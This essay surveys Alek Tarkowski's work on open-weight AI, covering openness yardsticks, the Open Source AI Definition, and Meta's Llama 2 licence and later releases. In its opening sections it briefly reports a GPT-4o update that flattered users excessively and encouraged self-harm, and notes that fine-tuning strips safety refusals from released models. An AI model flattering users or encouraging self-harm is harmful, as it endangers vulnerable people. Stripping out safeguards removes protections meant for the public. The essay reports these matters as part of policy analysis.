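# Alek Tarkowski on open-weight AI and safety

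## Alek Tarkowski and the dispute over releasing model weights

Alek Tarkowski is a Polish sociologist and campaigner who has spent about twenty years working on how people share knowledge, culture and software online. He is director of strategy at Open Future, a European think tank for the digital commons, meaning resources such as Wikipedia that a community builds and maintains. According to his website, he founded the think tank with Paul Keller in 2020. According to his official biography, Open Future's *Alek Tarkowski*, he helped found the Polish branch of Creative Commons in 2005. Creative Commons provides free licences that let authors give everyone permission to copy and reuse their work, and Tarkowski sat on its board from 2021 to 2024. Between 2008 and 2011 he was a strategic adviser to Poland's prime minister and co-wrote the report "Poland 2030". In 2010 he set up Centrum Cyfrowe,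 a Polish organisation that promotes openness and internet users' rights, and he ran it for ten years. He now sits on the board of Wikimedia Europe, which represents Wikipedia's supporting organisations in Europe. So he came to AI from copyright reform and public policy, not from computer science or AI safety research, and this background shows in which harms he writes about.

### Weights and licences

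Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Most users never have them. When someone types a question into a chatbot, it goes to the company's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. The company can record or filter the request, turn the customer away, or replace the model at short notice.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds other parts or the licence restricts its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, lists Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as examples. People who download such a model can study its inner workings, share copies, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on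 new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, and speakers of a small language might fine-tune one to write their language properly. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A person who can download something may still lack permission to use it. In software, a licence gives that permission, and "open source" has a fairly strict meaning, set out in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition*. The licence must let people modify the program and distribute what they make under the same terms. It may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour. A licence that excludes arms manufacturers or the developer's commercial rivals is therefore not open source, however much it lets everyone else do.

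Such a licence is more useful for ordinary software than for an AI model. A programmer who has the source code can read what a program does, correct it and rebuild it. Nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights in this way, and the developer usually withholds the training data and training code. Many models that their makers call open source are therefore only open-weight, and a good part of Tarkowski's later work deals with how to grade the difference.

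### What the two sides say

People who want to limit the release of model weights start from the fact that nobody can undo it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not roll back in the same way. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* treats as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined misuser will find a copy that somebody stored or reposted.

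Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are released. A company running its own service can filter out dangerous requests and answers, but someone who downloads the model can leave those filters off. Refusals trained into the model take more effort to remove, but fine-tuning does remove them, sometimes by accident. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, said in its European policy submission *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that thousands of variants with safeguards removed were already in circulation. It also warned against applying the arguments for open source software directly to advanced AI, which challenges anyone with Tarkowski's background.

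Supporters of release point out that outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about risk, acknowledge that R1's release made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

The other large argument concerns dependence. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, then lifted the controls within weeks. Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) that the episode showed that decisions made outside Europe can give and withdraw access to the best systems. She also rejects the idea that "secret is safer", arguing that closed systems hide mistakes and make security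 a matter of trusting a brand. The June episode is good evidence that customers of a closed service are exposed. It is weaker evidence for releasing every frontier model, since a government or hospital that loses access needs only one adequate alternative. Baker also concedes that adopting someone else's open model brings no knowledge of its training data and little influence over its future development.

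Both sides accept most of these facts, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out together in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They list scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the spread of power among the benefits, and lost oversight and removable safeguards among the dangers. They also note that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, but can always release a closed model later. However, they point out that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the added danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The two sides still disagree about how dangerous a model has to be before release is a mistake, and who should decide. The question comes up often because the leading open-weight models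 are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

### "Just saying open it up"

Tarkowski's starting point predates most of this dispute. In 2022 he gave a long interview to *Deep Dive: AI*, a podcast from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open source definition. He was speaking for himself, to an audience that might have expected him to recommend more open source.

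Tarkowski preferred the term "automated decision-making" to "artificial intelligence" because what matters to the person affected is that a human no longer decides. His example was a Polish system for deciding on unemployment benefits, which many people suspected contained AI. A Polish foundation investigated and found an algorithm simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet. An official asked ten questions, and some very basic functions turned the answers into a yes or a no. Tarkowski still thought the system was a problem, but an outsider could at least work out how it reached its answer. He said this is much harder with machine learning, which he compared to a black box.

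This led to the remark that matters most for his later views. He said the open licence had solved many problems of access to code and content, but AI shows "the limits of just saying open it up". Much of the technology was already built on open code, and that did nothing about the black boxes or the possible harms. This reasoning is sound, because the code that trains and runs a neural network is fairly general, and what the system has learned is in its weights. An agency could publish all the code, and a rejected applicant would still not know why they were rejected.

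Tarkowski still thought open-sourcing code was "a really good idea", and he wanted to keep the spirit of open source while looking for new solutions. He was criticising open code, and did not discuss whether a company should publish the weights of a powerful model. Published weights let researchers run tests that published code does not, so his remark is not an argument against releasing them. He was concerned about unfair decisions, surveillance and the treatment of people with little power to object, and did not mention engineered pathogens or large-scale cyberattacks.

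The European Union's AI Act, then a year-old proposal, set out to address those harms, and Tarkowski supported its approach of regulating uses according to their risk. The draft banned a short list of practices, including government scoring of citizens and, with exceptions for public security, live identification of people by cameras. For high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, education, policing and migration, it required impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and disclosure that an AI system is in use. Tarkowski was glad to see a ban on social scoring under discussion. He was especially worried about uses in migration, as he was speaking from Poland while refugees were arriving from Ukraine. He also wanted a procedure for revising the lists of banned and high-risk uses, since Europe tends to rewrite such laws once every twenty years and the technology changes almost yearly.

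Unlike many digital rights campaigners, Tarkowski wanted regulators to ask about good uses of AI too. For example, a legislator can treat a public register of AI systems purely as a means of restraining a dangerous technology, or can use it to find out where the technology works well and for whom. He thought that people debating risk tended to forget the second use, and that open source and open content communities were good at raising it.

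Tarkowski also argued that law can reduce harm but cannot create competence. His example was a city's school system, whose staff have little capacity to deal with complex technology. Unless someone builds that capacity, the schools "will basically be dependent on vendors". He accepted regulating vendors as one answer, but he was more interested in public bodies having their own specialists who could understand and work with open source systems. This was a version of the dependence argument, made four years before the June 2026 suspension. It is more demanding than the usual version because it requires institutions to have staff who can run a model, as well as free access to it.

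When asked what "open" ought to mean, Tarkowski gave the example of MegaFace, a dataset that researchers assembled from some 3 million photographs of people, many of them shared online under Creative Commons licences. It became a standard tool for testing face recognition, and its users turned out to include the military and surveillance industries. Tarkowski said many people saw something wrong with this, even if everyone had followed the licence terms. They had pictured "some very positive internet culture" when they shared their photos. He doubted that regulation could cover all such cases, and also looked to community standards and to panels where ordinary citizens say how they want these systems to work.

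The case is relevant to model weights. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, and Open Future set up *AI_Commons* to study the photographs, focusing on that irrevocability and the unintended uses. In *AI_Commons white paper*, Tarkowski and Warso thought the lessons could help govern other parts of AI technology as well as datasets. Tarkowski had therefore already worked on a release that nobody could take back and that strangers used in ways the givers disliked. The parallel is limited because the photographs exposed the people in them, whereas a misused model can injure people who had no part in making or releasing it.

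### The Paradox of Open

The interview builds on *The Paradox of Open* (Keller and Tarkowski, 2021), an essay Tarkowski wrote with his co-founder. In it, they look back on almost twenty years in the open movement, the loose alliance of people behind free software, Wikipedia, open-access science and Creative Commons. They argue that openness both challenges and enables concentrations of power.

The two men argue that in the early 2000s the movement's opponents were publishers and entertainment companies, which held power by restricting access, and that free sharing worked well against them. Then a few large platforms came to control much of the internet. Anyone may use an openly released resource, but not everyone has the servers, engineers and customers to profit from it, so in their view open resources now mostly strengthen whoever is best equipped to exploit them. In the full text on Open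 Future's site, they include themselves among the advocates who had paid too little attention to the harm that permissive sharing can do. They still call openness "not obsolete", partly because open access and free reuse remain among the strongest challenges to exclusive control by companies and states.

Tarkowski later narrowed the idea. In Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), an analysis of a Meta release that he wrote alone, he describes the paradox as the largest technology companies exploiting digital public goods without giving back to the commons. This complaint is about reciprocity, and it suggests remedies that the general thesis about power does not, such as requiring heavy users to contribute something in return.

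The sharpest reply came from the legal scholar James Boyle, a friend of both men. *Misunderestimating openness* argues that the powerful will always get more out of any resource than the powerless, so the only useful question is whether they would gain even more in a closed world. Boyle thought they would. He also doubted that the open movement should take on competition policy and privacy, which have their own movements, and he warned that making open datasets scarcer would protect the companies that already own data. The face photographs partly support him, since a social network that already held its users' pictures had the least need of anyone else's. His test is the right one to apply to a given release, but it does less to answer the people in the photographs, who objected to how their faces were used rather than to which company benefited most.

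Keller and Tarkowski had not proposed to close anything. Two years later, in Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), they reported that open activists were divided over whether to tackle power imbalances at all. On the photograph problem, they reported that AI training datasets contained 100 million openly licensed images, a quarter of all such photographs. They thought openness alone suited much public, non-personal data and publicly funded media. Where it does not suffice, they wanted the commons to have rules and institutions that protect individual rights and the public interest, though they admitted that to "design the gatekeepers of open" sounds like another paradox.

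Tarkowski's support for open AI is therefore conditional. He judges a release by who can use it, what they owe in return and whether anyone governs the result. His colleagues Zuzanna Warso and Keller made a similar argument in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023). They wrote that openness alone will not democratise AI while a handful of firms hold the computing power and the data, but that any alternative to those firms must itself be open.

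The paradox only partly fits the dispute over weights. It concerns exploitation by large companies, which regulators can find and which have something to give back. People worried about safety fear that a downloader may be a criminal group that will ignore any duty to the commons. Keller and Tarkowski wrote that open licences make resources easier to exploit "by anyone for any purpose", which covers both cases, but their essay is about platforms.

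## Openness as a matter of degree

Tarkowski's support for open AI is conditional, so he needs a way to judge how open a release is. Ordinary software is usually either open or not, depending on whether its source code comes with an open source licence. An AI model has many more parts, and none of them serves quite the same function as source code.

### The parts of a model

Developers write a neural network's design, called its architecture, as code, and training then produces the weights. A developer can also share or withhold the training code, the code that runs the finished model, the tests that measured it, the training data, and documents such as a research paper or a "model card" describing the model's intended uses. A few developers also publish intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights from various points in training that let researchers follow how the model learned.

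Which parts of a model release people need depends on what they want to do. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own notes needs the weights and some code, but not the original training data. A researcher who suspects that a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data has to look at that data. Someone who wants to reproduce the model from scratch needs the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. Classifying a release as simply open or not open hides the fact that it can give the hospital everything it needs and still be nearly useless to the researcher.

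White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Model Openness Framework* that open source licences suit a model's architecture, which is code, but not its weights, which they regard as data. Developers put software licences on weights anyway, and the legal consequences have not been tested in court. White and colleagues also cite a count in which almost 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

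### Three yardsticks

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face drew up an early scale with six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In a fully closed system, nobody outside the developer has access. Staged release comes next, as when OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or app, and API access lets them connect their own programs to it. A downloadable system gives people a copy of the weights, and a fully open system also provides everything else, including the training data.

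Solaiman weighed risk as well as openness. Moving towards the open end of her scale makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. A cautious release in the middle of the scale can also fail, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation published, sorts releases by completeness. White and colleagues list 17 components and three classes:

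- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation, including a summary of the training data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints.

The licence test is still pass or fail, so a release gets no class if the licence on its weights restricts their use. White and colleagues warn readers not to mistake their classes for a gradient of openness. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model that over 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open, but White and colleagues don't count it as open, because its licence forbids certain uses.

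The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is a binary test. A system passes if anyone may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must release the weights and the code, but need only describe the training data. The description must cover where all the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can get any data that is public or for sale.

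Training data narrowly missed the list of required components. In early 2024 volunteers voted on which components people need to exercise those four freedoms, and training datasets ended up in a category called "maybe required". The Open Source Initiative set the cutoff just above that category, a choice it described as arbitrary, and then checked whether the resulting test would let in releases that plainly were not open source. Llama 2 and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, failed the test, while OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, passed.

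### Three models on the yardsticks

Three releases show how much measures of openness differ. None of these models is still near the frontier, but outsiders have examined how open they are.

| Model | Solaiman's gradient | Model Openness Framework | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Downloadable | No class | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Downloadable | Class III, perhaps generously | Fails |
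| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | Fully open | Class I, judging by its components | Should pass |

Llama 2 is downloadable, although Meta asked people to fill in a form first. It qualifies for none of White and colleagues' classes because they list its licence among those that are not open. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the European Union does not recognise Llama 2 as open source either.

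DeepSeek-R1 has a better licence. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* noted that it carries the standard open source MIT licence, while the company's V2 and V3 models came with DeepSeek's own terms. Smith and colleagues report that R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025. That rating is open to doubt because Class III requires a summary of the training data, and Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) found that DeepSeek had withheld its data and crucial parts of the training process. They were writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which treats openness as a matter of degree. The failure in the last column is more certain. Open Data Initiative's *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025) reports that the company shared neither code nor training data, and that an analyst for the Open Source Initiative confirmed that DeepSeek does not meet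 the definition.

The OLMo Team's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the weights, full training data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2. These include the parts that distinguish Class I. The Open Source Initiative reviewed an earlier OLMo, so OLMo 2's pass in the table is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the initiative's definition does not require the training data. Artificial Analysis (2025), which compares AI models, ranked the OLMo family first in its openness index.

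Llama 2 and R1 are at the same level on Solaiman's scale, and both fail the binary test. Only the Model Openness Framework separates them, because it covers the licence as well as the components. That difference matters to anyone Meta's licence excludes.

### The quarrel over training data

Tarkowski and Keller assessed the new definition within a week, in Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). They thought the definition's main value was in making clear what is not open source AI. They also welcomed its requirement to describe training data, at a time when developers were disclosing less because they feared competitors and copyright claims. They took Meta's public disagreement with the definition as a sign that it was already putting pressure on companies.

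Tarkowski and Keller's main reservation was that a system could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition without open data. The Initiative had relied on model developers, who said they do not need the original dataset to modify a system. Tarkowski and Keller accepted that this was the correct choice from the developers' point of view. They added that openly licensed material is too scarce and too uniform to train a large model, so almost all open developers depend on text scraped from the web.

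Open data campaigners, however, want data shared for its own sake, and they object to a definition that implies AI can be open while its data stays closed. Tarkowski and Keller had some sympathy with this view. They argued that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy, and that training data is the closest thing a model has to a source.

They saw two solutions. One was a tiered standard like the Model Openness Framework, which recognises open data without requiring every developer to supply it. The other was to rename systems that meet the current definition and keep "open source" for those that include open data. They said the definition requires roughly what many observers call open weights. It requires more than that, since DeepSeek-R1 has open weights and a permissive licence but doesn't meet it.

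A tiered standard would probably have settled less than they hoped. The EU's AI Act treats open source systems more leniently, so somebody would still have to decide which tiers count as open source. Their second proposal settles that question, but it would exclude most of the models now described as open source.

The Open Source Initiative defended a binary test, arguing that people need to know which systems comply. Under a tiered system, a company can advertise the tier it has reached and keep quiet about what is missing. Tarkowski (2025) reports a related fear among critics that models such as Google's Gemma, which comes without its training data, could qualify as open if open data is optional. He wrote the paper, *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, in partnership with the Initiative after a workshop of 18 experts.

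In practice, it is hard to establish whether an AI system is open. Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative set out to review 13 systems, and most could not finish because they could not find the documentation. The Initiative took this as a reason to keep certifying licences rather than individual systems.

The legal argument against requiring open data is stronger. Tarkowski distinguishes four kinds of data:

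- open data, which anyone may reuse, such as OpenStreetMap's;
- public data, which anyone can reach online;
- obtainable data, which a developer can buy or get permission to use;
- unshareable data, such as confidential records.

A hospital might train a useful model on patient records, but it could not lawfully publish them, so an open-data requirement would exclude the model whatever else the hospital released. Some communities also withhold data because they expect powerful outsiders to exploit it, which is another example of the paradox of open.

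None of this excuses a company that could publish its data but chooses not to. Tarkowski and Keller thought the effect of requiring open data depended largely on whether there is an "openness gap", a large stock of data that its holders could open but have not. If there is, a requirement might have led holders to release some of it; otherwise, it would mainly have disqualified models. They did not say whether they believed such a gap exists, and Smith and colleagues describe the dispute over data as still unresolved in 2026. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) propose replacing the contested name with "open spectrum AI".

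### How Tarkowski's standard changed

Tarkowski had asked for less in 2023. In an analysis of Llama 2 that he wrote alone for Open Future, he said that a model could be called "open source" even if its training data was hidden, and that Llama 2 did not qualify because of its licence. He wanted the open source community to set a norm of disclosing where data comes from. But he thought that Mozilla's idea of requiring developers to release the data might be "overly strong", because the law lets them train on some material that is not openly licensed. In *Commons-based data governance*, a webinar for the Open Source Initiative, he and Warso then discussed whether such a requirement was feasible. By November 2024 he and Keller wanted to reserve the name "open source" for systems with open data.

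Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues set out the strictest version in *Public AI* (May 2025), a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They call a model "open" if its architecture, weights and some documentation are available under open source licences, and "open source" only if the developer also releases the code, data and documentation behind it, all under free and open source licences. They acknowledge that other definitions exist.

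As written, this is even stricter than Class I, which accepts training datasets under any licence or none. A developer can publish a collection of scraped web pages but cannot put other people's writing under an open licence, so a literal reading would exclude nearly every large model. The authors do not seem to read it so literally, since they call OLMo "fully open source" and elsewhere in the paper ask for open training datasets only "where possible".

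The white paper has four authors, including Cailean Osborne, who also co-wrote the Model Openness Framework, so its wording is not Tarkowski's alone. It still continues the direction of the 2024 analysis. Tarkowski had gone from asking developers to describe their data to treating the release of that data as part of full openness.

### Publicness, and what open source leaves out

The white paper also contains a six-level "gradient of publicness", which Sieker and colleagues say was inspired by Solaiman. It measures not only whether people have open access to a resource, but also whether the resource serves public goals and how far the public controls or funds it. The scale applies to software, datasets and computing centres as well as models. PyTorch, a programming library that Meta released, is at the lowest level. The EU's part-publicly funded supercomputers are at level 3, although the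 terms of access to them may be unclear. OLMo is at level 5 rather than 6 because the Allen Institute trained it on Google's computers. The example at level 6 is Alia, a language model that a public research centre in Barcelona trained on its own supercomputer. Sieker and colleagues say that Llama and DeepSeek's models help other people to build things, but that secrecy about training data limits how public they are.

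This follows from *The Paradox of Open*, since a company can use a perfectly open model for purely private ends. But none of the three measures of publicness covers how dangerous a model is, whereas Solaiman's scale set the benefits of access against the difficulty of controlling misuse. She considered the components that help people replicate a model especially risky. Sieker and colleagues also want support for a fully open source "capstone model" close to the state of the art, which would belong at the end of Solaiman's scale where misuse is hardest to control. A government could use their gradient to decide what to fund, but it would need something else to decide whether a given model is safe to release.

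Tarkowski's later work moves further from the question of what counts as open. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, including an open source strategy. Tarkowski and Aditya Singh responded in Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026). They liked the plans to favour open source in public purchasing and to pay for the upkeep of essential software, but objected that the strategy left out shared resources other than code, such as Wikimedia's projects and OpenStreetMap. They warned that without a shared pool of European data, Europe might get capable open models that relied on data it did not control.

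Tarkowski and Singh wrote that open source is "just a license" and should be a starting point for governing technology as a commons. Taken literally, this conflicts with the white paper, in which open source also means releasing data and code, but they were writing mainly about software and the limits of licences. A licence lets people use something, but it doesn't fund maintenance or require the companies that profit from it to contribute. Tarkowski and Singh wanted rules to secure those contributions and lasting institutions to look after the shared resources.

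## Open-washing and the Llama 2 licence

In July 2023 Meta released the language model Llama 2 and described it as "open source, available for free and for commercial use". A few weeks later Tarkowski, as sole author, published a long analysis of the release on Open Future's site. He asked whether it was open-washing, by which he meant releasing something that looks open source but does not keep to open source development.

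Open-washing takes two forms. A developer can call a model "open source" but publish it under a licence that withholds freedoms the term implies, such as the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Or the developer can hold back parts that people need to study or rebuild the model, such as the training data, even if the licence is permissive. Meta did both with Llama 2. The first problem is much easier to fix, since a company can switch to a standard licence at any time, while publishing the data may be unlawful.

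Someone who thinks openness comes in degrees can still call a label false, even though almost every release is open to some extent, because "open source" refers to a particular point on the scale. The fat content of milk also varies, but a shop that sells whole milk as skimmed is mislabelling it. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, judged both the label and the degree of openness when he told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was a far more open release.

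Tarkowski also asked whether each term of the release complied with the existing open source standard and, separately, whether it might be a good idea even if it did not, since he did not regard that standard as "set in stone" and was looking for new, "open(ish)" ways to share models.

### The terms of the licence

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2, as it had for an earlier model called OPT. Tarkowski thought its core read like a typical open source licence. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying, but other terms limit that permission.

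One restriction in the Llama 2 licence is an acceptable-use policy, which forbids a long list of activities. Tarkowski accepted that the open source standard rules out such restrictions, though he thought a revised standard might allow them. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* defends the existing rule by arguing that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Its example is the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, which engineers now use in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets.

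The licence also forbids using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Tarkowski objected to this term most strongly. Researchers without much money had recently found that they could improve weak models cheaply by training them on answers from stronger ones. Stanford's Alpaca project started the trend, and more than a dozen projects had combined data from OpenAI's models with the first Llama. Llama 2 could otherwise have supplied such answers, or data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Tarkowski therefore thought the ban would harm research on open source models, and that this mattered more than its breach of the standard. In his view, Meta wanted the benefits of open collaboration while building a "moat" against its competitors.

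He conceded that researchers disagreed about how well this kind of training worked. Meta's later practice suggests that he was right to think it valuable. Verdict reports that Meta first trained Muse Glimmer, a small model released in August 2026, on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. The method, called logit distillation, trains the small model to match the probabilities that the large one assigns to each possible next word. Anyone with a model's weights can obtain those probabilities in full, so Llama 2 was well suited to this method, but its licence prohibited using it that way.

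Under the last disputed term, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Tarkowski called this an anti-competitive measure against a narrow group of big technology firms.

He concluded that the two anti-competitive terms, the ban on improving other models and the user cap, disqualified Llama 2 as open source. The Open Source Initiative also concluded that Llama 2 was not open source, but it cited the cap and the acceptable-use policy, not the ban on improving other models. Tarkowski's addition seems fair, since training a competing model is surely one of the "fields of endeavour" that the Initiative's rules protect.

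### A user cap in other hands

Tarkowski agreed that the user cap broke the open source standard, but he thought the idea had merit. A cap addresses the paradox of open by stopping the largest companies from exploiting a shared resource without giving anything back, while leaving everyone else free to use it. But Meta is one of those companies, so its cap protected a large firm's property from other large firms. Tarkowski wanted smaller entities to adopt caps to protect a commons.

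If a group of universities released a model under such a licence, Google or Meta would have to ask for permission to use it, and the universities could demand money, computing time or improvements to the model in return. Tarkowski did not say what the terms should be, but the cap is presumably meant to lead to a bargain of this kind, since merely keeping large companies out would not benefit the commons.

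Copying Meta's wording would not be enough for a smaller body. The Llama 2 licence applies its cap of 700 million users only once, at the model's release, so a company that passes the cap a year later keeps all its rights. The cap also does not apply to a company that receives Llama 2 inside a finished product from another licensee. Meta could accept these gaps because it had lawyers and a short list of rivals to watch. A university consortium would need tighter terms, and enough money to enforce them against some of the richest companies in the world.

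Tarkowski expected many open source advocates to reject the idea because they think a licence should treat all users alike. The Open Source Initiative did not dispute that Meta might want to keep Llama from its competitors, but said that doing so meant the licence was not open source. A capped model from a university would not be open source either. Tarkowski argued that nobody should stretch the term "open source" to cover releases that fail the standard, so by his argument the university would have to call its model something else, at least until the standard changed.

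### The form, the data and the citizen panel

To download Llama 2, people had to fill in a short form with their contact details and wait for a link by email. Tarkowski found this unusual for open source code and could not tell what the form was for, or whether Meta checked the answers. The form was easy to avoid, because the licence lets anyone who has the model post a copy elsewhere.

He was more troubled by Meta's failure to disclose its training data. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta described the training process and the safety work in detail, but described the data only as "a new mix of publicly available data". It had listed its sources for the first Llama. Tarkowski inferred that the company now saw its training data as a potential liability. The change between the two papers, made when the sourcing of training data had become highly controversial, supports this guess about Meta's motive.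 Under a licence clause that he did not discuss, anyone who sues over a claim that the model or its outputs infringe their rights loses permission to use the model. An author who suspected that Meta had trained Llama 2 on her books could not check a list of sources, and would lose her licence if she sued to find out.

Tarkowski also credited Meta with investing heavily in red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that the developer can correct it. Other companies tended to present such testing as an alternative to open release, and he thought Meta was showing that a developer could do both. He noted the critics' reply that people can retrain an open model fairly easily to remove its safety mechanisms, but didn't try to rebut it.

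Meta had also announced a Generative AI Community Forum, a citizen panel that would give feedback on principles for governing Llama 2. Tarkowski saw this as a possible step towards public participation in AI development, but said the critical question was how far companies would follow such a panel's advice. A second initiative, the Open Innovation AI Research Community, was meant to support outside researchers. He thought the licence would significantly reduce the community's value, because members could not use what they learned from Llama's outputs to improve anyone else's model.

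### Meta's reply

When Meta released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that open source drives innovation because it lets many more developers build with new technology. That is a reason to release weights, and many developers did build with Llama 2, but it doesn't justify calling a licence that excludes some developers open source.

Meta gave a fuller answer in October 2024, when the Open Source Initiative published its definition of open source AI. According to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024), a spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions do not cover the complexities of today's models. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Meta said it agreed with the Initiative on many things, but not on this. According to The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source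 purists*, the company also objected to a pass-or-fail test, arguing that large models are so costly and complex that openness has to be a spectrum, with developers deciding for themselves how to release their work. Meta added that few models met the Initiative's definition and that none of those was state of the art.

Tarkowski would accept some of this, since he too thought the old standard needed revising for AI, and he and Keller later favoured a tiered one. But the complaint about Llama's licence does not depend on any definition of open source AI. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* points out that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences fail the older definition for ordinary software, and that the Initiative's dispute with Meta began before the new definition existed. The cost of training a model may justify restricting its use, but it does not justify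 describing the restricted model as unrestricted. If each developer decides what "open source" means, users cannot tell what the label means without reading the licence.

Ali Farhadi, who directs the Allen Institute for AI, welcomed the Llama models as a step in the right direction but said they "are just not open source." His institute makes the rival OLMo models, so he has an interest in the matter, but he takes the same position as Lambert.

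### Later licences

Meta dropped the term that Tarkowski thought most harmful to research. By September 2024, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) allowed people to use the model and its outputs to improve other models. If they distributed the result, its name had to begin with "Llama". Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) has the same rule. A research group may dislike advertising Meta in its own model's name, but these licences allow it to do the research.

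The Llama 4 licence still has the 700 million user cap, and by then Meta had also added a much broader exclusion. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to any multimodal model, meaning one that handles images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. They may still use products that other people build with it. The exclusion covers Llama 4 Scout, one of the first Llama 4 models. The Decoder reports that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act. This term shut out every developer in the EU, including the small firms and public bodies that Open Future wants to help, while the user cap affected only a handful of giant companies. The 2023 criticism of the licence therefore applied to Llama 4 with more force.

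Meta's label had improved, however. A Euronews report from April 2025, which the Open Source Initiative reposted, said Meta was calling Llama 4 "open weight" after the criticism. Meta had also become slightly less vague about data. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025) mentions public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with Meta's chatbot, but doesn't let anyone inspect this material.

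In 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new family of models called Muse. It kept the first, Muse Spark, proprietary, though Zuckerberg promised "new open source models" to come, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August the company released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no user cap and no list of forbidden uses. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". In 2024 an analyst told SiliconANGLE that Meta would never meet the Initiative's definition because rivals could then use its models for free. The release of Glimmer, which rivals can use for free, casts doubt on that prediction.

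Meta released a larger model, Muse Spark Open, in October on less generous terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" use the model for free. If other developers have to pay or ask permission, the licence fails the open source standard much as Llama 2's did. But Meta accurately calls the model open-weight, so Tarkowski's charge of mislabelling does not apply. The company has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as its reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology.

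Users also no longer have to accept a restrictive licence to get a capable open-weight model. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's R1 has none of the terms that Tarkowski objected to in Llama 2. The main complaint about R1 and Glimmer is the missing training data. Verdict reports only that Glimmer's first-stage mix was similar to Muse Spark's, which is little help to readers who don't know what Meta used for Muse Spark.

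Calling these two models open source would not have been open-washing by Tarkowski's 2023 standard, which tolerated hidden data, but it would be by the stricter standard he and Keller proposed in November 2024.

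## Safety rules for open models and the case for restricting them

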